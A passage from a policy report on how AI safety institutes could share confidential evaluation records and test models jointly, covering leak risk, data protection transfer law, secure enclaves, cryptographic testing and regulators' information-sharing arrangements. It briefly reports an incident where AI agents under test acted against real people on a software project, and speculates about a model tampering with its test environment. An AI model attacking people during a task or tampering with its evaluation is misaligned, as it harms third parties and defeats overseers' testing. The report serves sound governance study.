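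But adding recipients may raise the risk of a leak at each one. Investigators would soon find the source of a leak among 20 readers, but an official who is one of 500 may expect to escape notice. If that raised each body's risk from 2% to 3%, the chance of at least one leak among ten bodies would be 26%.

The table shows how fewer recipients and better security would change the original estimate.

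| Recipients | Yearly risk at each | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 2% | 18% |
| Ten | 1% | 10% |
| Three | 2% | 6% |
| Three | 1% | 3% |

Logging who opens the report and giving each recipient a slightly different copy could help lower the risk at each body, because people are less likely to leak when investigators can trace them. Neither would do much against a foreign intelligence service that didn't mind being discovered. Redaction limits the damage from a leak, even if the leak remains just as likely. A leaked report with the attack technique removed might embarrass the developer but would be much less useful to a criminal.

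AISI could also reduce the risk of a leak by sharing later. If the report has to stay secret only for the four weeks before a launch, and each recipient's 2% yearly risk is spread evenly, the chance of a leak among ten recipients in that time is about 1.5%. The risk is probably higher in those weeks, because rivals and journalists want the result most just before the launch. Even if it were three times as high, the chance would be under 5%, which AISI might accept for an urgent warning but not for a routine score.

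## Does data protection law limit the sharing of test records?

Data protection law covers only records that contain personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person, and few test records contain any. Britain and the EU restrict sending such data to other countries, and the simplest legal route does not cover CAISI. An institute can usually remove the personal details and send the rest, but this doesn't work when those details are the finding itself, as when an AI agent has attacked a real person.

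### Which test records contain personal data?

A benchmark score does not identify anyone. School mathematics questions often mention a child, but the child is invented. Even a full test record may identify no real person except the tester named in the log.

However, a model can reproduce someone's address or phone number from its training data. A transcript also contains personal data if the model generates a false claim about a named person, such as that a professor took bribes. There is no general exemption for public figures or for details that anyone can find online.

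Studies that measure how much a model helps people complete a task produce more personal data than tests of the model alone. The institute may hold each participant's name, qualifications and answers, and removing the names may not make the records anonymous if, for example, only one participant was a veterinary virologist.

Real users' conversations are the most sensitive source, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. Institutes can often do without them. NNSA and Anthropic, for example, used artificial prompts instead for their nuclear classifier.

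Tests of AI agents can also involve outsiders who never agreed to take part. For example, AISI's record of the July attack on a software project probably includes the usernames of people who work on the project.

### What AISI must do before sending personal data

AISI first needs a lawful basis, which is a legally recognised reason for using the data. A government body would normally rely on its public task. AISI must then send only what the recipient needs, a rule called minimisation. To check AISI's scoring, CAISI would need the prompts and the model's answers, but probably not the testers' names.

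A transfer abroad must also meet one of three conditions, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* restated for Britain with effect from 5 February 2026:

- Ministers have approved transfers to that country or recipient, usually called an adequacy finding.
- The sender has put appropriate safeguards in place.
- A narrow exception applies.

EU law has the same structure. The EU assesses whether the other country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own, while Britain assesses whether it is "not materially lower" than British protection.

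These rules would still apply if AISI kept the transcripts in London and let CAISI log in to read them. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, counts an Australian company's access to personal data on a British server as a transfer.

British law has an exemption from the transfer rules where national security requires it. AISI might use it for an urgent warning about a cyberattack, but could hardly use it for a routine comparison of scores.

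Records sent from CAISI to AISI face fewer limits, because the United States has no general equivalent of these transfer rules. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies disclose about US citizens and permanent residents, but only from files that they retrieve by a person's name or other identifier. CAISI probably files its transcripts by model and test, in which case the Act would seldom apply.

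### Which members of the Network have an adequacy finding?

Adequacy is the easiest condition to meet, since the sender needs no special agreement. But many findings cover only businesses. According to the ICO's *Is the restricted transfer covered by adequacy regulations?*, Britain's findings for Canada and Japan apply only to the private sector. In the ICO's example, a British department sending staff to a conference in Ottawa can rely on adequacy to give their names to the hotel, but not to the Canadian government department hosting them.

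| Recipient | Does adequacy cover a transfer from AISI? | From the EU AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No, certified businesses only | No, certified businesses only |
| Canada's institute | No, private sector only | No, private sector only |
| Japan's institute | No, private sector only | No, private sector only |
| South Korea's institute | Yes | Yes |
| France's institute | Yes | Not needed inside the EU |
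| EU AI Office | Yes | Not applicable |
| AISI | Not applicable | Yes |
| Institutes in Australia, Kenya and Singapore | No | No |

After Britain changed its data protection law in 2025, the European Commission reviewed the new Act and concluded that Britain still protects personal data adequately.

To send personal data to the United States, both the EU and Britain rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies promise to follow certain privacy rules. Britain takes part through the UK Extension. According to the ICO's *How does the UK Extension to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework work?*, only businesses regulated by the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join. This excludes government agencies, including CAISI, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the scheme. AISI could therefore use the scheme to send records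 to an American developer that had certified, but not to CAISI.

The framework is also under challenge from a French member of parliament, who has appealed to the EU's highest court to annul it. After the US Supreme Court let President Trump remove an FTC commissioner without cause, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked the European Commission in July 2026 to review the framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that it remained in force in November, with more than 3,700 participating companies. If the framework ended, those companies would face trouble, but exchanges between institutes would hardly be affected because institutes cannot use it.

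### Safeguards and exceptions

Without adequacy, two public bodies can sign a legally binding agreement that protects the people concerned, or use a less formal administrative arrangement, such as a memorandum of understanding. According to the ICO, the administrative arrangement must include effective and enforceable rights for those people. The ICO must also authorise it, and the sender must complete a risk assessment.

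The Act makes this a little easier for institutes. The standard for a reasonable assessment depends partly on the amount of data, so AISI would have less to do for 40 transcripts than for 40,000. British public bodies can also make these agreements with anyone who performs public functions, which probably includes Singapore's university-based institute.

The most relevant exception covers transfers that are necessary for "important reasons of public interest". The ICO (2020) considered it in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which wanted records from British financial firms. According to the law firm Goodwin (2021), the ICO said firms could use the exception after assessing each case, but should not make it their normal practice. By the same reasoning, AISI could probably use it for one important warning that had to name somebody, but not for a monthly delivery of transcripts.

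Ministers could give AISI more certainty in two ways, though they do not appear to have used either. The Act lets them specify when a transfer counts as necessary for important reasons of public interest, and an urgent regulation can take effect before Parliament approves it. They could also approve transfers to CAISI without making a finding about the whole US government, if they were satisfied that its data protection was good enough.

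### The securities regulators' arrangement

Financial regulators have already solved a harder version of this problem. A regulator investigating fraud often has to send a foreign counterpart the names of suspects, and the message would be useless without them. Many counterparts are in countries without an adequacy finding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, thought the transfers might be "too repeated and massive" to qualify for an exception.

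The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions therefore drafted one administrative arrangement for regulators on both sides to sign. EDPS (2019) published the text with its decision to let ESMA use it. The main terms are these:

- **Purpose:** The recipient may use the data for its regulatory work and for nothing incompatible with that.
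- **Onward sharing:** The recipient needs the sender's written consent to pass the data to a third party, which must promise similar protection. Within its own country, the recipient can skip this for some enforcement work, or when the law compels disclosure. If the law compels it, the recipient must tell the sender first and use every available exemption to limit what it discloses.
- **Individual rights:** People can ask what a regulator has transferred about them and have mistakes corrected, unless secrecy rules or an investigation prevent it.
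- **Complaints:** The regulators try to settle a complaint, then offer mediation or something similar. A sender that believes the recipient has broken the terms must stop sending data until the recipient fixes the problem.
- **Oversight:** A group of regulators reviews how members apply the terms and can recommend removing one that does not.

The arrangement is not legally binding. People enforce their rights under each country's own laws, and the recipient has a reason to comply because the sender may stop sending data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) accepted this combination as appropriate safeguards, on the condition that national authorities monitored the arrangement in practice, made their approval depend on full compliance with every clause, and suspended transfers if the protection failed. The EDPS also required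 ESMA to report annually on the number of transfers and complaints.

Institutes could copy most of this. They would replace the regulatory purpose with testing AI models and warning about dangers, so that CAISI could not give AISI's transcripts to immigration officials, for example. The consent rule would protect people better than the notice rule in the Australia–Canada memorandum. If a journalist requested the transcripts from CAISI and the law required their release, CAISI would have to tell AISI beforehand and use whatever privacy exemptions it could.

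Individual rights would be harder to copy. The Privacy Act would give a British study participant few rights to enforce against CAISI, and a promise in a non-binding memorandum might not satisfy the ICO. The 2019 opinion is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Board stated that it did not decide whether any other arrangement would be approved, and in 2020 the EU's highest court took a stricter view of the safeguards that transfers need. AISI would have to persuade the ICO that its safeguards were sufficient, and the AI Office would have to persuade the EDPS.

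The Board received the securities regulators' draft on 2 January 2019, and ESMA had its authorisation ten weeks later, on 13 March. Several rounds of discussion had come before that. Institutes that want an arrangement for emergencies would therefore need to negotiate it well in advance.

### AISI sends CAISI 5,000 transcripts

Suppose AISI has tested a model and wants CAISI to check its scoring. The developer has agreed, and neither classification nor export controls prevent the exchange. Forty of AISI's 5,000 transcripts name real people. The model mentions politicians in passing in 20 of them and gives the addresses of private individuals in 12, and the other eight come from named participants in a study.

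AISI has to find these 40 first. At two minutes each, reading all 5,000 transcripts would take about 167 hours. Having software pick out 300 suspicious ones for a person to read would cut that to about ten hours, but the software would probably miss a few of the 40.

The simplest solution is to delete the 40 transcripts. CAISI would still get 99.2% of the record, and the overall success rate could not change by more than about 0.8 percentage points. But if AISI was testing whether the model reveals private addresses, it would be deleting the best evidence.

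Pseudonymisation keeps more of the record. AISI replaces each name with a code and keeps the list that links codes to names. This suits the eight study participants, since CAISI can judge the answers of "participant 17" without knowing who that is. It works less well for politicians, whom a reader may recognise from the rest of the text, though AISI could cut the passing mention. For the 12 addresses, AISI could replace each one with a false address and note whether the original was correct, but CAISI would have to trust the note.

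Pseudonymised transcripts remain personal data for AISI because it can reverse the codes, but they may not be personal data for CAISI. In September 2025 the EU's highest court accepted that this can depend on whether the recipient has a reasonable way to identify anyone. The ruling does not bind British courts, so AISI would be safer removing anything that could identify a person than relying on codes alone.

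Under an authorised arrangement, AISI could send CAISI the complete transcripts if CAISI needed them. Data minimisation would still apply, so AISI would have to explain why CAISI needed the participants' names, which AISI probably couldn't do.

| Method | What CAISI receives | What AISI has to do | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4,960 transcripts | Find and remove 40 | Checking overall scores |
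| Pseudonymisation | 5,000 transcripts, 40 of them altered | Replace names and check for other clues | Studies with human participants |
| Transfer under an arrangement | Up to 5,000 complete transcripts | Negotiate terms, get the ICO's approval and assess the risk | Findings that depend on who somebody is |

For this exchange, AISI would probably send the 4,960 untouched, edit the other 40 and manage without an arrangement.

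The July incident would be a harder case. Deleting the runs in which agents acted against real people would remove the conduct that another institute needed to study. Replacing the usernames might not hide anyone's identity, because a reader could find the project by searching the internet for the code the agent submitted. To share those runs in full, AISI would need an arrangement or an exception. It could send a written account of the agents' actions much sooner.

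Even so, data protection law is a smaller obstacle than the others. A developer could block the sharing of all 5,000 transcripts by refusing consent, and an official could do the same by classifying the test. Data protection law affects only 40 of them, and AISI can deal with most of those in a few days without asking anyone's permission. The law would matter more if institutes began exchanging large collections of real users' conversations, because it is hard to remove all personal data from them and the users never expected a foreign government to read them.

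### What institutes have published

No institute in the Network appears to have published a policy on personal data in test records. AISI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) covers only visitors to its website and people who contact it. It still names the science ministry as the body responsible for their data, although AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office.

Australia and Canada have come closest to a public position. They state in their memorandum that they do not intend to share personal information under it. Their officials would therefore have to remove personal information from a test record before sending it, or find another legal basis for sharing the few transcripts where a name matters.

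## Can governments test together without handing over models or test questions?

A developer rarely lets the weights of an unreleased model leave its own systems, and an institute may not want to show its test questions to anyone. But a test needs the model and the questions in the same place. Governments can deal with this through simple methods, such as inviting a partner's staff to visit, or through special hardware and cryptography. The simple methods would work now but require more trust. The most advanced published trials have used a small model that was already on sale.

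Suppose Canada's institute has 500 secret questions about attacks on water-treatment plants and wants to try them on an unreleased American model. AISI can query the model, but Canada can't.

### Sending people to London

Canada could send two specialists to work beside AISI's staff. The specialists would question the model through AISI's connection, read the answers and try new approaches, while the weights stayed with the developer. AISI could watch what they did and stop them from taking files home.

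However, AISI would probably see the questions, and so might the developer, whose systems would process them. The visitors would also remember what they saw. If the developer let them take part but not report to Ottawa, Canada would gain little except experience. A secondment might be easier to arrange, because an agreement that covers AISI's "staff" could cover a Canadian on loan. But that person would owe AISI the same secrecy as its other employees do.

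Britain and the United States plan to exchange staff under their 2025 memorandum, but neither appears to have announced a visit to test an unreleased model.

### Giving Canada a remote connection

The developer could instead give Canada an account. It could limit access to named people, cap the number of queries and block downloads. Canada's testers could work from their own country and adapt their questions as they went.

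The two sides would probably disagree about logs. The developer would want them in case a tester misused the model or someone stole the account, but the logs would contain Canada's questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that a promise not to keep the logs may not be enough, because questions could still get into training data by accident. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. That research concerned public benchmarks, which developers can easily collect from the web without meaning to, so the risk to an institute's private questions is probably lower.

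### Sending the test to AISI

Canada could also send AISI the questions and scoring software and get back a score. No Canadian would use the model, so limits on foreign access would matter less. But AISI would see the questions, the developer might too, and the developer's confidentiality terms could still cover the score.

Canada would also have to specify the test precisely. In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, small differences in instructions and software moved scores by five or ten percentage points. The Network reported that members then discussed registering their plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Even with a precise plan, Canada would have to trust AISI's score unless AISI could also send the test record.

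### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program in encrypted memory and proves to outsiders which program it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt its memory, so the cloud company that owns the computer can't read the contents.

The chip also calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This process, called attestation, lets each side check the software before sending any secrets. The software still has to be safe, because an enclave can correctly run a program that sends everything to the wrong person.

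Canada and the developer could run the 500 questions as follows:

1. **Write the code.** The developer supplies a fake model that accepts the same commands as the real one, and Canada supplies fake questions in the real format. Each side can then write and try its code without seeing the other's secrets.
2. **Approve it.** Each side reads the other's code. The developer can hide parts of its own if software confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. They also agree on who will receive the score.
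3. **Start the enclave and check it.** One side rents the machine. Its only extra power is to switch the machine off. Both sides compare the signed hash with the one they expect, and stop if it doesn't match.
4. **Send the secrets.** The developer sends the weights and Canada sends the questions, both through encrypted connections.
5. **Run the test.** The enclave puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and sends the score to the agreed recipient.
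6. **Shut it down.** The enclave deletes what remains, and its memory key disappears.

### What the pilots tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried this procedure with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. They used no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The test ran on an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

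The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The write-up doesn't include a score, but five rows would have been too few to show much about a model.

Two pilots with real secrets followed, both testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In one, AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent AI testing, used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. In the other, Singapore's institute used private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

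The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In the first pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers.

The technical report gives no scores, number of questions or run time. It describes the model as "frontier-class", but the AVERI test ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model must be much smaller than the leading ones. The pilots are good evidence that a large developer and a government institute will trust an enclave with real secrets, but weak evidence that an enclave would work for several weeks of tests on a new model.

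AVERI also accepted less protection than the full design offers. Google found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't check all the code. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google as the developer, the cloud company and part of the checking process, although the design is meant to keep testers from having to trust any one company that much. An institute could insist on a cloud that the developer doesn't own.

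CAISI has also started work on these methods, under its March 2026 research agreement with OpenMined. The agreement extends to material that is secret for national security reasons. But the only example in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) is measuring AI's effects on workers, such as higher productivity, so CAISI may not begin with dangerous capabilities. CAISI does not appear to have published any results.

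Hospitals have much the same problem with patient records. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data in an enclave without exposing the data or the model's code.

### Are enclaves fast enough?

Encryption slows a model down, but not by enough to rule out most tests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured 11.5% to 20.2% less output on one H100 when the model handled several requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that Nvidia's newer B200 chips lost about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may prefer a low figure, but they compared encrypted and ordinary runs on the same machine.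 Even a 40% loss would only stretch a three-day automated test to five days.

Their machine had eight chips and ran models of up to 397 billion parameters. Larger models may need many machines working together, and neither study measured that.

### Cryptography without special chips

In multiparty computation, two sides calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Each splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces. The developer might split a weight of 7 into 12 and −5, then send Canada only the −5. Canada couldn't work out the weight from the −5 alone. Canada would split its questions in the same way. Both would calculate with the pieces and combine only the results.

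Adding is easy, because each side adds its own pieces. Multiplying usually requires the two sides to exchange data, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token (a word or part of one). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) identifies this traffic as the main overhead. It instead uses fully homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate directly on encrypted data, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

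*SecMoE* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tried multiparty methods on models like GPT-2. One system, *FuseFSS* (2026), was tested on inputs of 128 tokens and is secure only if both sides follow the agreed steps. An institute could not yet use these methods for a long test of a leading model.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the questions itself and proves that a particular set of weights produced the answers, without revealing the weights. Canada would know that the developer hadn't substituted another model, but the developer would see the questions.

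The cost of such proofs varies enormously:

- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large on ordinary processors.
- zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds for one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own method is far faster, but its proofs include some of the weights, which a developer would want to hide.
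- FlashProve, a newer system, needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses, according to *Sable* (2026).

If FlashProve's rate held for a model that used a trillion parameters per token, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine minutes of chip time. Canada's 500 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about 78 hours, which the developer could divide among many chips. If an AI agent produced a million tokens in one attempted cyberattack, proving them would take more than six days of chip time. The true figure would probably be higher, since FlashProve's rate comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens and longer texts take more chip time per token.

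### The methods compared

The table applies each method to the Canadian test. All six need the developer's cooperation.

| Method | Who can use or see the model? | Who sees the questions? | Who sees the outputs and score? | Who or what must they trust? | Main legal barriers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to AISI | Visitors can query it | Canada, AISI and perhaps the developer | Visitors and AISI, perhaps the developer | Visitors to keep the developer's secrets | Confidentiality terms, security clearances |
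| Remote connection | Canada can query it | Canada, and the developer unless it keeps its promise not to look | Canada, perhaps the developer | The developer with the questions, Canada with the model | Confidentiality terms, possible export controls on remote use |
| Test sent to AISI | Only AISI queries it | Canada, AISI and perhaps the developer | AISI sees both, Canada gets the score | AISI to run the test properly | Confidentiality of the score, classification |
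| Enclave | Only the developer sees the weights | Only Canada | Whoever the two sides choose | The chip maker, the approved code and the site's physical security | Export controls, classification |
| Multiparty computation | Only the developer sees the weights | Only Canada | Whoever the two sides choose | The cryptography, and often each other to follow the steps | Export controls, classification |
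| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the developer | Canada and the developer | Canada and the developer | The cryptography, and the developer with the questions | Confidentiality terms, classification |

### What an enclave can still give away

Attackers have broken enclaves. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists research that includes attacks using cheap hardware placed between a processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation from an early generation of AMD's enclave chips.

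Location therefore matters. A developer might not want its weights in a building that a foreign government controls, and Canada might not want its questions in the developer's data centre. The two could use a third company's site, but they would still depend on the chip makers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, which may bother an ally that wants to keep secrets from the US government.

Information can also leak through a side channel, such as how long a calculation takes. The 2024 pilot team warned that when many chips work together, the timing of their messages could reveal details of the model's design.

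The score can reveal too much. Canada's code could hide stolen weights in a "score" thousands of digits long, which is one reason the developer has to read the code first. A score rounded to a whole percentage has only 101 possible values, so it can carry very little hidden information. Repeated tests can still reveal more. If Canada ran all 500 questions and then 499, comparing the exact numbers of correct answers would show whether the model had answered the missing question correctly. The developer could prevent this by limiting the number of runs.

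Rounding scores doesn't help when the overall result is the secret. Officials who saw a score of 90% on Canada's test would know that the model was dangerous, even without seeing any answers.

### Testers who need to read the answers

An enclave is best suited to tests with fixed questions. Much of AISI's testing is less predictable, because staff devise new attacks based on what the model writes. Anthropic was also in daily contact with its government testers during critical periods, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

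An enclave can send answers back to testers, as it did for AVERI. But if each new test attack required new code and each approval took 28 minutes, approvals for ten attempts would take more than four and a half hours. The developer could instead approve a simple chat program once and let Canada enter any prompt. But the developer would have no way to notice a tester using a reduced-safeguard model to plan a real attack, or collecting answers to train a rival model. Capping the number of queries would limit how many answers a tester could collect, but might not prevent a real attack.

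AI agents are even harder to test because they need computers to work on. An enclave that blocked outside connections would help contain them, and might have prevented the harm AISI risked in July when it allowed internet access. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would also halt if a model tampered with its test environment, because the hash would no longer match. That seems optimistic because the chip measures software as it loads, so it could miss later changes unless the designers added more checks.

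### Encrypted access and the law

Encryption doesn't remove the legal limits on sharing. Sending weights to an enclave in Ottawa would still be an export, even if no Canadian could read them. Keeping the enclave in Virginia would avoid exporting them, but the Commerce Department could still object to foreign use, as it did in June.

Classified test questions remain classified even inside an enclave. If the United States wanted to use NNSA's nuclear questions in a joint test, it would need a machine approved for Restricted Data, and the commercial clouds used in the pilots were not set up for that.

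## How do drug, financial and nuclear regulators exchange confidential information?

Drug, securities and nuclear regulators have shared companies' confidential information across borders for decades, mostly under written commitments that are not legally binding. These commitments work because national laws set out what officials may release, and because a regulator that breaks a commitment may receive no more information. AI institutes could copy many of the terms, but most lack the legal powers that these regulators have.

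### Drug companies' secrets at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. The company has to show the agency its trial results and explain how it makes the drug, so the FDA holds secrets that competitors would like to see.

Under 21 CFR 20.89, the FDA can share some confidential company information with foreign agencies that do similar work. According to the text on FindLaw, the foreign agency must first state in writing that it has legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose the information unless the company gives permission or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.

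The FDA can then share the information only if the company consents in writing or the FDA finds that telling the other government about a product's safety, efficacy or quality would serve public health. An institute whose testing agreement required consent would not have the second option.

The regulation is stricter about trade secrets, such as the steps in a manufacturing process. The FDA may send these abroad only if the company expressly agrees. But a foreign scientist who visits the FDA for a joint review or long-term training may read them there. The FDA keeps physical control of the documents, and the visitor signs a secrecy commitment and declares no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. In June 2026 the FDA and Britain's medicines regulator began placing a member of staff in each other's headquarters, which could make this kind of access easier to arrange (FDA, 2026).

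### Why redacted reports were not enough

For years, the FDA received complete factory inspection reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) but had to black out trade secrets in the reports it sent back. Pharmaceutical Executive's *US and EU Regulators Seek to Reduce Pharma Inspections* explains that the missing details could have helped European inspectors judge whether a manufacturing problem would affect public health. For example, if an FDA inspector found that a filter had failed but the rest of the process was blacked out, European inspectors couldn't tell whether a later step would have removed the contamination.

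The redactions also wasted inspectors' time. About 45% of the FDA's foreign inspections were in Europe, where experienced local inspectors regularly visited many of the same factories. Neither side could easily skip a visit if it couldn't read the other's findings.

A redacted test record would cause similar trouble for institutes. The teams in the Network's 2024 pilot had to read each other's logs to find out why their scores differed.

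A 2012 amendment to section 379 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the FDA give trade secrets to a foreign government without the company's consent. First, the health secretary or the FDA's commissioner must certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The foreign government must also agree in writing to keep them secret until the company permits disclosure or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.

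The FDA can share trade secrets with a foreign government in only two situations. It may share inspection findings that the other government has the authority to obtain itself, if that government will use them only for civil regulation. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that a drug is likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA may also share other trade secrets as part of an investigation or to alert the other government that it may need to investigate.

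The 2012 law also lets the FDA refuse freedom of information requests for some drug information from foreign agencies, provided the agency supplied it voluntarily, on condition of secrecy and under a written agreement. The protection lasts for the period set in the agreement, or 36 months if none is set. Congress and the courts can still demand the information.

The FDA took five more years, until August 2017, to conclude a commitment with the European Commission and EMA. The agency clarified to Brennan (2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*) that it still had to sign one with each EU country before that country could see unredacted inspection reports.

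The EU bodies promised only limited secrecy. In the text published by the FDA, they promise to rely in good faith on the exceptions to disclosure in the EU's access-to-documents regulation, as the EU's highest court interprets them. If a court or parliament demands the information, they will ask for permission to tell the FDA. They may pass trade secrets to a member state's regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA. The commitment creates no legal obligations, and commitments of this kind never require the FDA to share anything, according to the FDA's *International Arrangements*.

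### What the FDA does after a leak

The FDA has a detailed procedure for handling breaches of confidentiality commitments. Its staff manual, *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), defines unauthorized disclosure broadly, to include hacking and passing information to another office of the same government that has not signed a commitment. Under a similar rule, AISI could not show a CAISI report to another British government office that had not signed one.

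According to the manual, foreign agencies have promised to tell the FDA about a suspected breach within one day of discovering it. FDA officials then decide whether to stop sharing while they investigate. The foreign agency asks whoever received the information to destroy or return it, and normally informs the company. Afterwards, the FDA may ask for better security or end the commitment. If FDA staff leak the information, the company can sue for damages, and the employees may face prosecution.

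The manual also describes an incident log, which shows whether each foreign agency has a clean record, has leaked before or no longer receives information. The FDA does not appear to publish the log, so outsiders can't tell how often its partners leak.

The newest commitments focus on computer security. In July 2026, FDA gave Japan a *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, in which it promises to follow the cybersecurity standards of NIST, the body that houses CAISI. FDA also promises to limit access to staff who need the information and to destroy the material when it no longer needs it, subject to federal record-keeping rules.

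Regulators had good reason to add such terms. In December 2020 EMA disclosed that hackers had obtained documents on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine from its systems. Some of the documents appeared online a few weeks later, and EMA said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. If an altered AI test report leaked, an institute might have to release more of the confidential original to prove that part of the leaked version was false.

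### One memorandum for 131 securities regulators

Suppose a trader in Toronto uses a London broker to buy shares in a New York company just before a takeover. The American regulator can see the purchase but may not know who made it. The broker knows but owes its customer confidentiality. The British regulator can order the broker to reveal the name.

Securities regulators used to exchange confidential information mainly through bilateral agreements. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) produced a single memorandum for all of them. It has 131 signatories, according to IOSCO's 2026 work programme, and a bilateral agreement between every pair would take 8,515 documents. IOSCO welcomed Belize as the latest signatory in May, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Members made 56 requests under the memorandum in 2003 and more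 than 3,000 a year by 2016.

Before a financial regulator can sign IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), it has to show that it has the necessary legal powers. It fills in the memorandum's questionnaire on which laws let it obtain bank and broker records, send them abroad and keep foreign information secret. A team of other regulators checks the answers against copies of the laws. An applicant that lacks a power can go on a list of members committed to obtaining it, then apply again. Full IOSCO membership now depends on signing, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 Years of Facilitating Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation*, so governments have had a reason to change their laws.

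To make a request, a regulator describes the suspected offence and explains why the information would help. The other regulator may refuse, for example if helping would break its own law or harm an essential national interest, but it has to explain why. The memorandum gives the trader and the broker no right to block the exchange. Regulators also promise to make reasonable efforts to send useful information without being asked.

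A securities regulator that receives information from another may use it for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related ones, including a criminal prosecution or a public hearing. It needs the supplier's consent for any other use. If a court orders disclosure, the recipient must first tell the supplier and claim whatever legal exemptions it can. The regulators' separate arrangement on personal data adds stricter rules for passing on people's names.

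The memorandum isn't legally binding, but if a member becomes unable or unwilling to follow it, IOSCO can set a deadline for improvement, order a full review by other regulators, publicise the failure, suspend the member or expel it. An expelled regulator must still protect the information it received earlier.

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) adds powers that investigators had come to need, such as obtaining auditors' working papers, compelling a witness to attend and, where local law allows, freezing assets. It has two lists of signatories, the first for regulators that can also obtain telephone and internet records and the second for those that cannot. A regulator that loses a power can move to the second list without having to leave the agreement.

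This version has far fewer signatories. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain joined 27 others in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. Kenya's securities regulator meets one of the most demanding standards for exchanging confidential financial information, even though Kenya had little control over the Network's early AI tests. Kenya's AI institute might also qualify for more access if the Network set a standard that applicants could work towards.

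Securities regulators have also had leaks. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' unpublished earnings announcements. According to the commission, traders made at least $4.1 million from them. The breach did not involve the memorandum, but weak security at a regulator also puts the files it receives from partners at risk.

### Nigeria's suspension from a financial network

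Adan and colleagues suggest another model from finance for the Network. They want institutes to consider secure protocols like those of financial intelligence units, the national offices that analyse reports of suspicious payments. They credit these protocols to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, but the units' secure network belongs to a separate body, the Egmont Group.

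The Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017, partly because of repeated concerns about how the unit protected confidential information. Nigeria passed a law making the unit independent, and the group lifted the suspension in September 2018. The pressure worked because Nigeria wanted the other members' information. Suspension from the AI Network would put less pressure on a member, because members have so far shared few secrets through it.

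### Supervisory colleges for international banks

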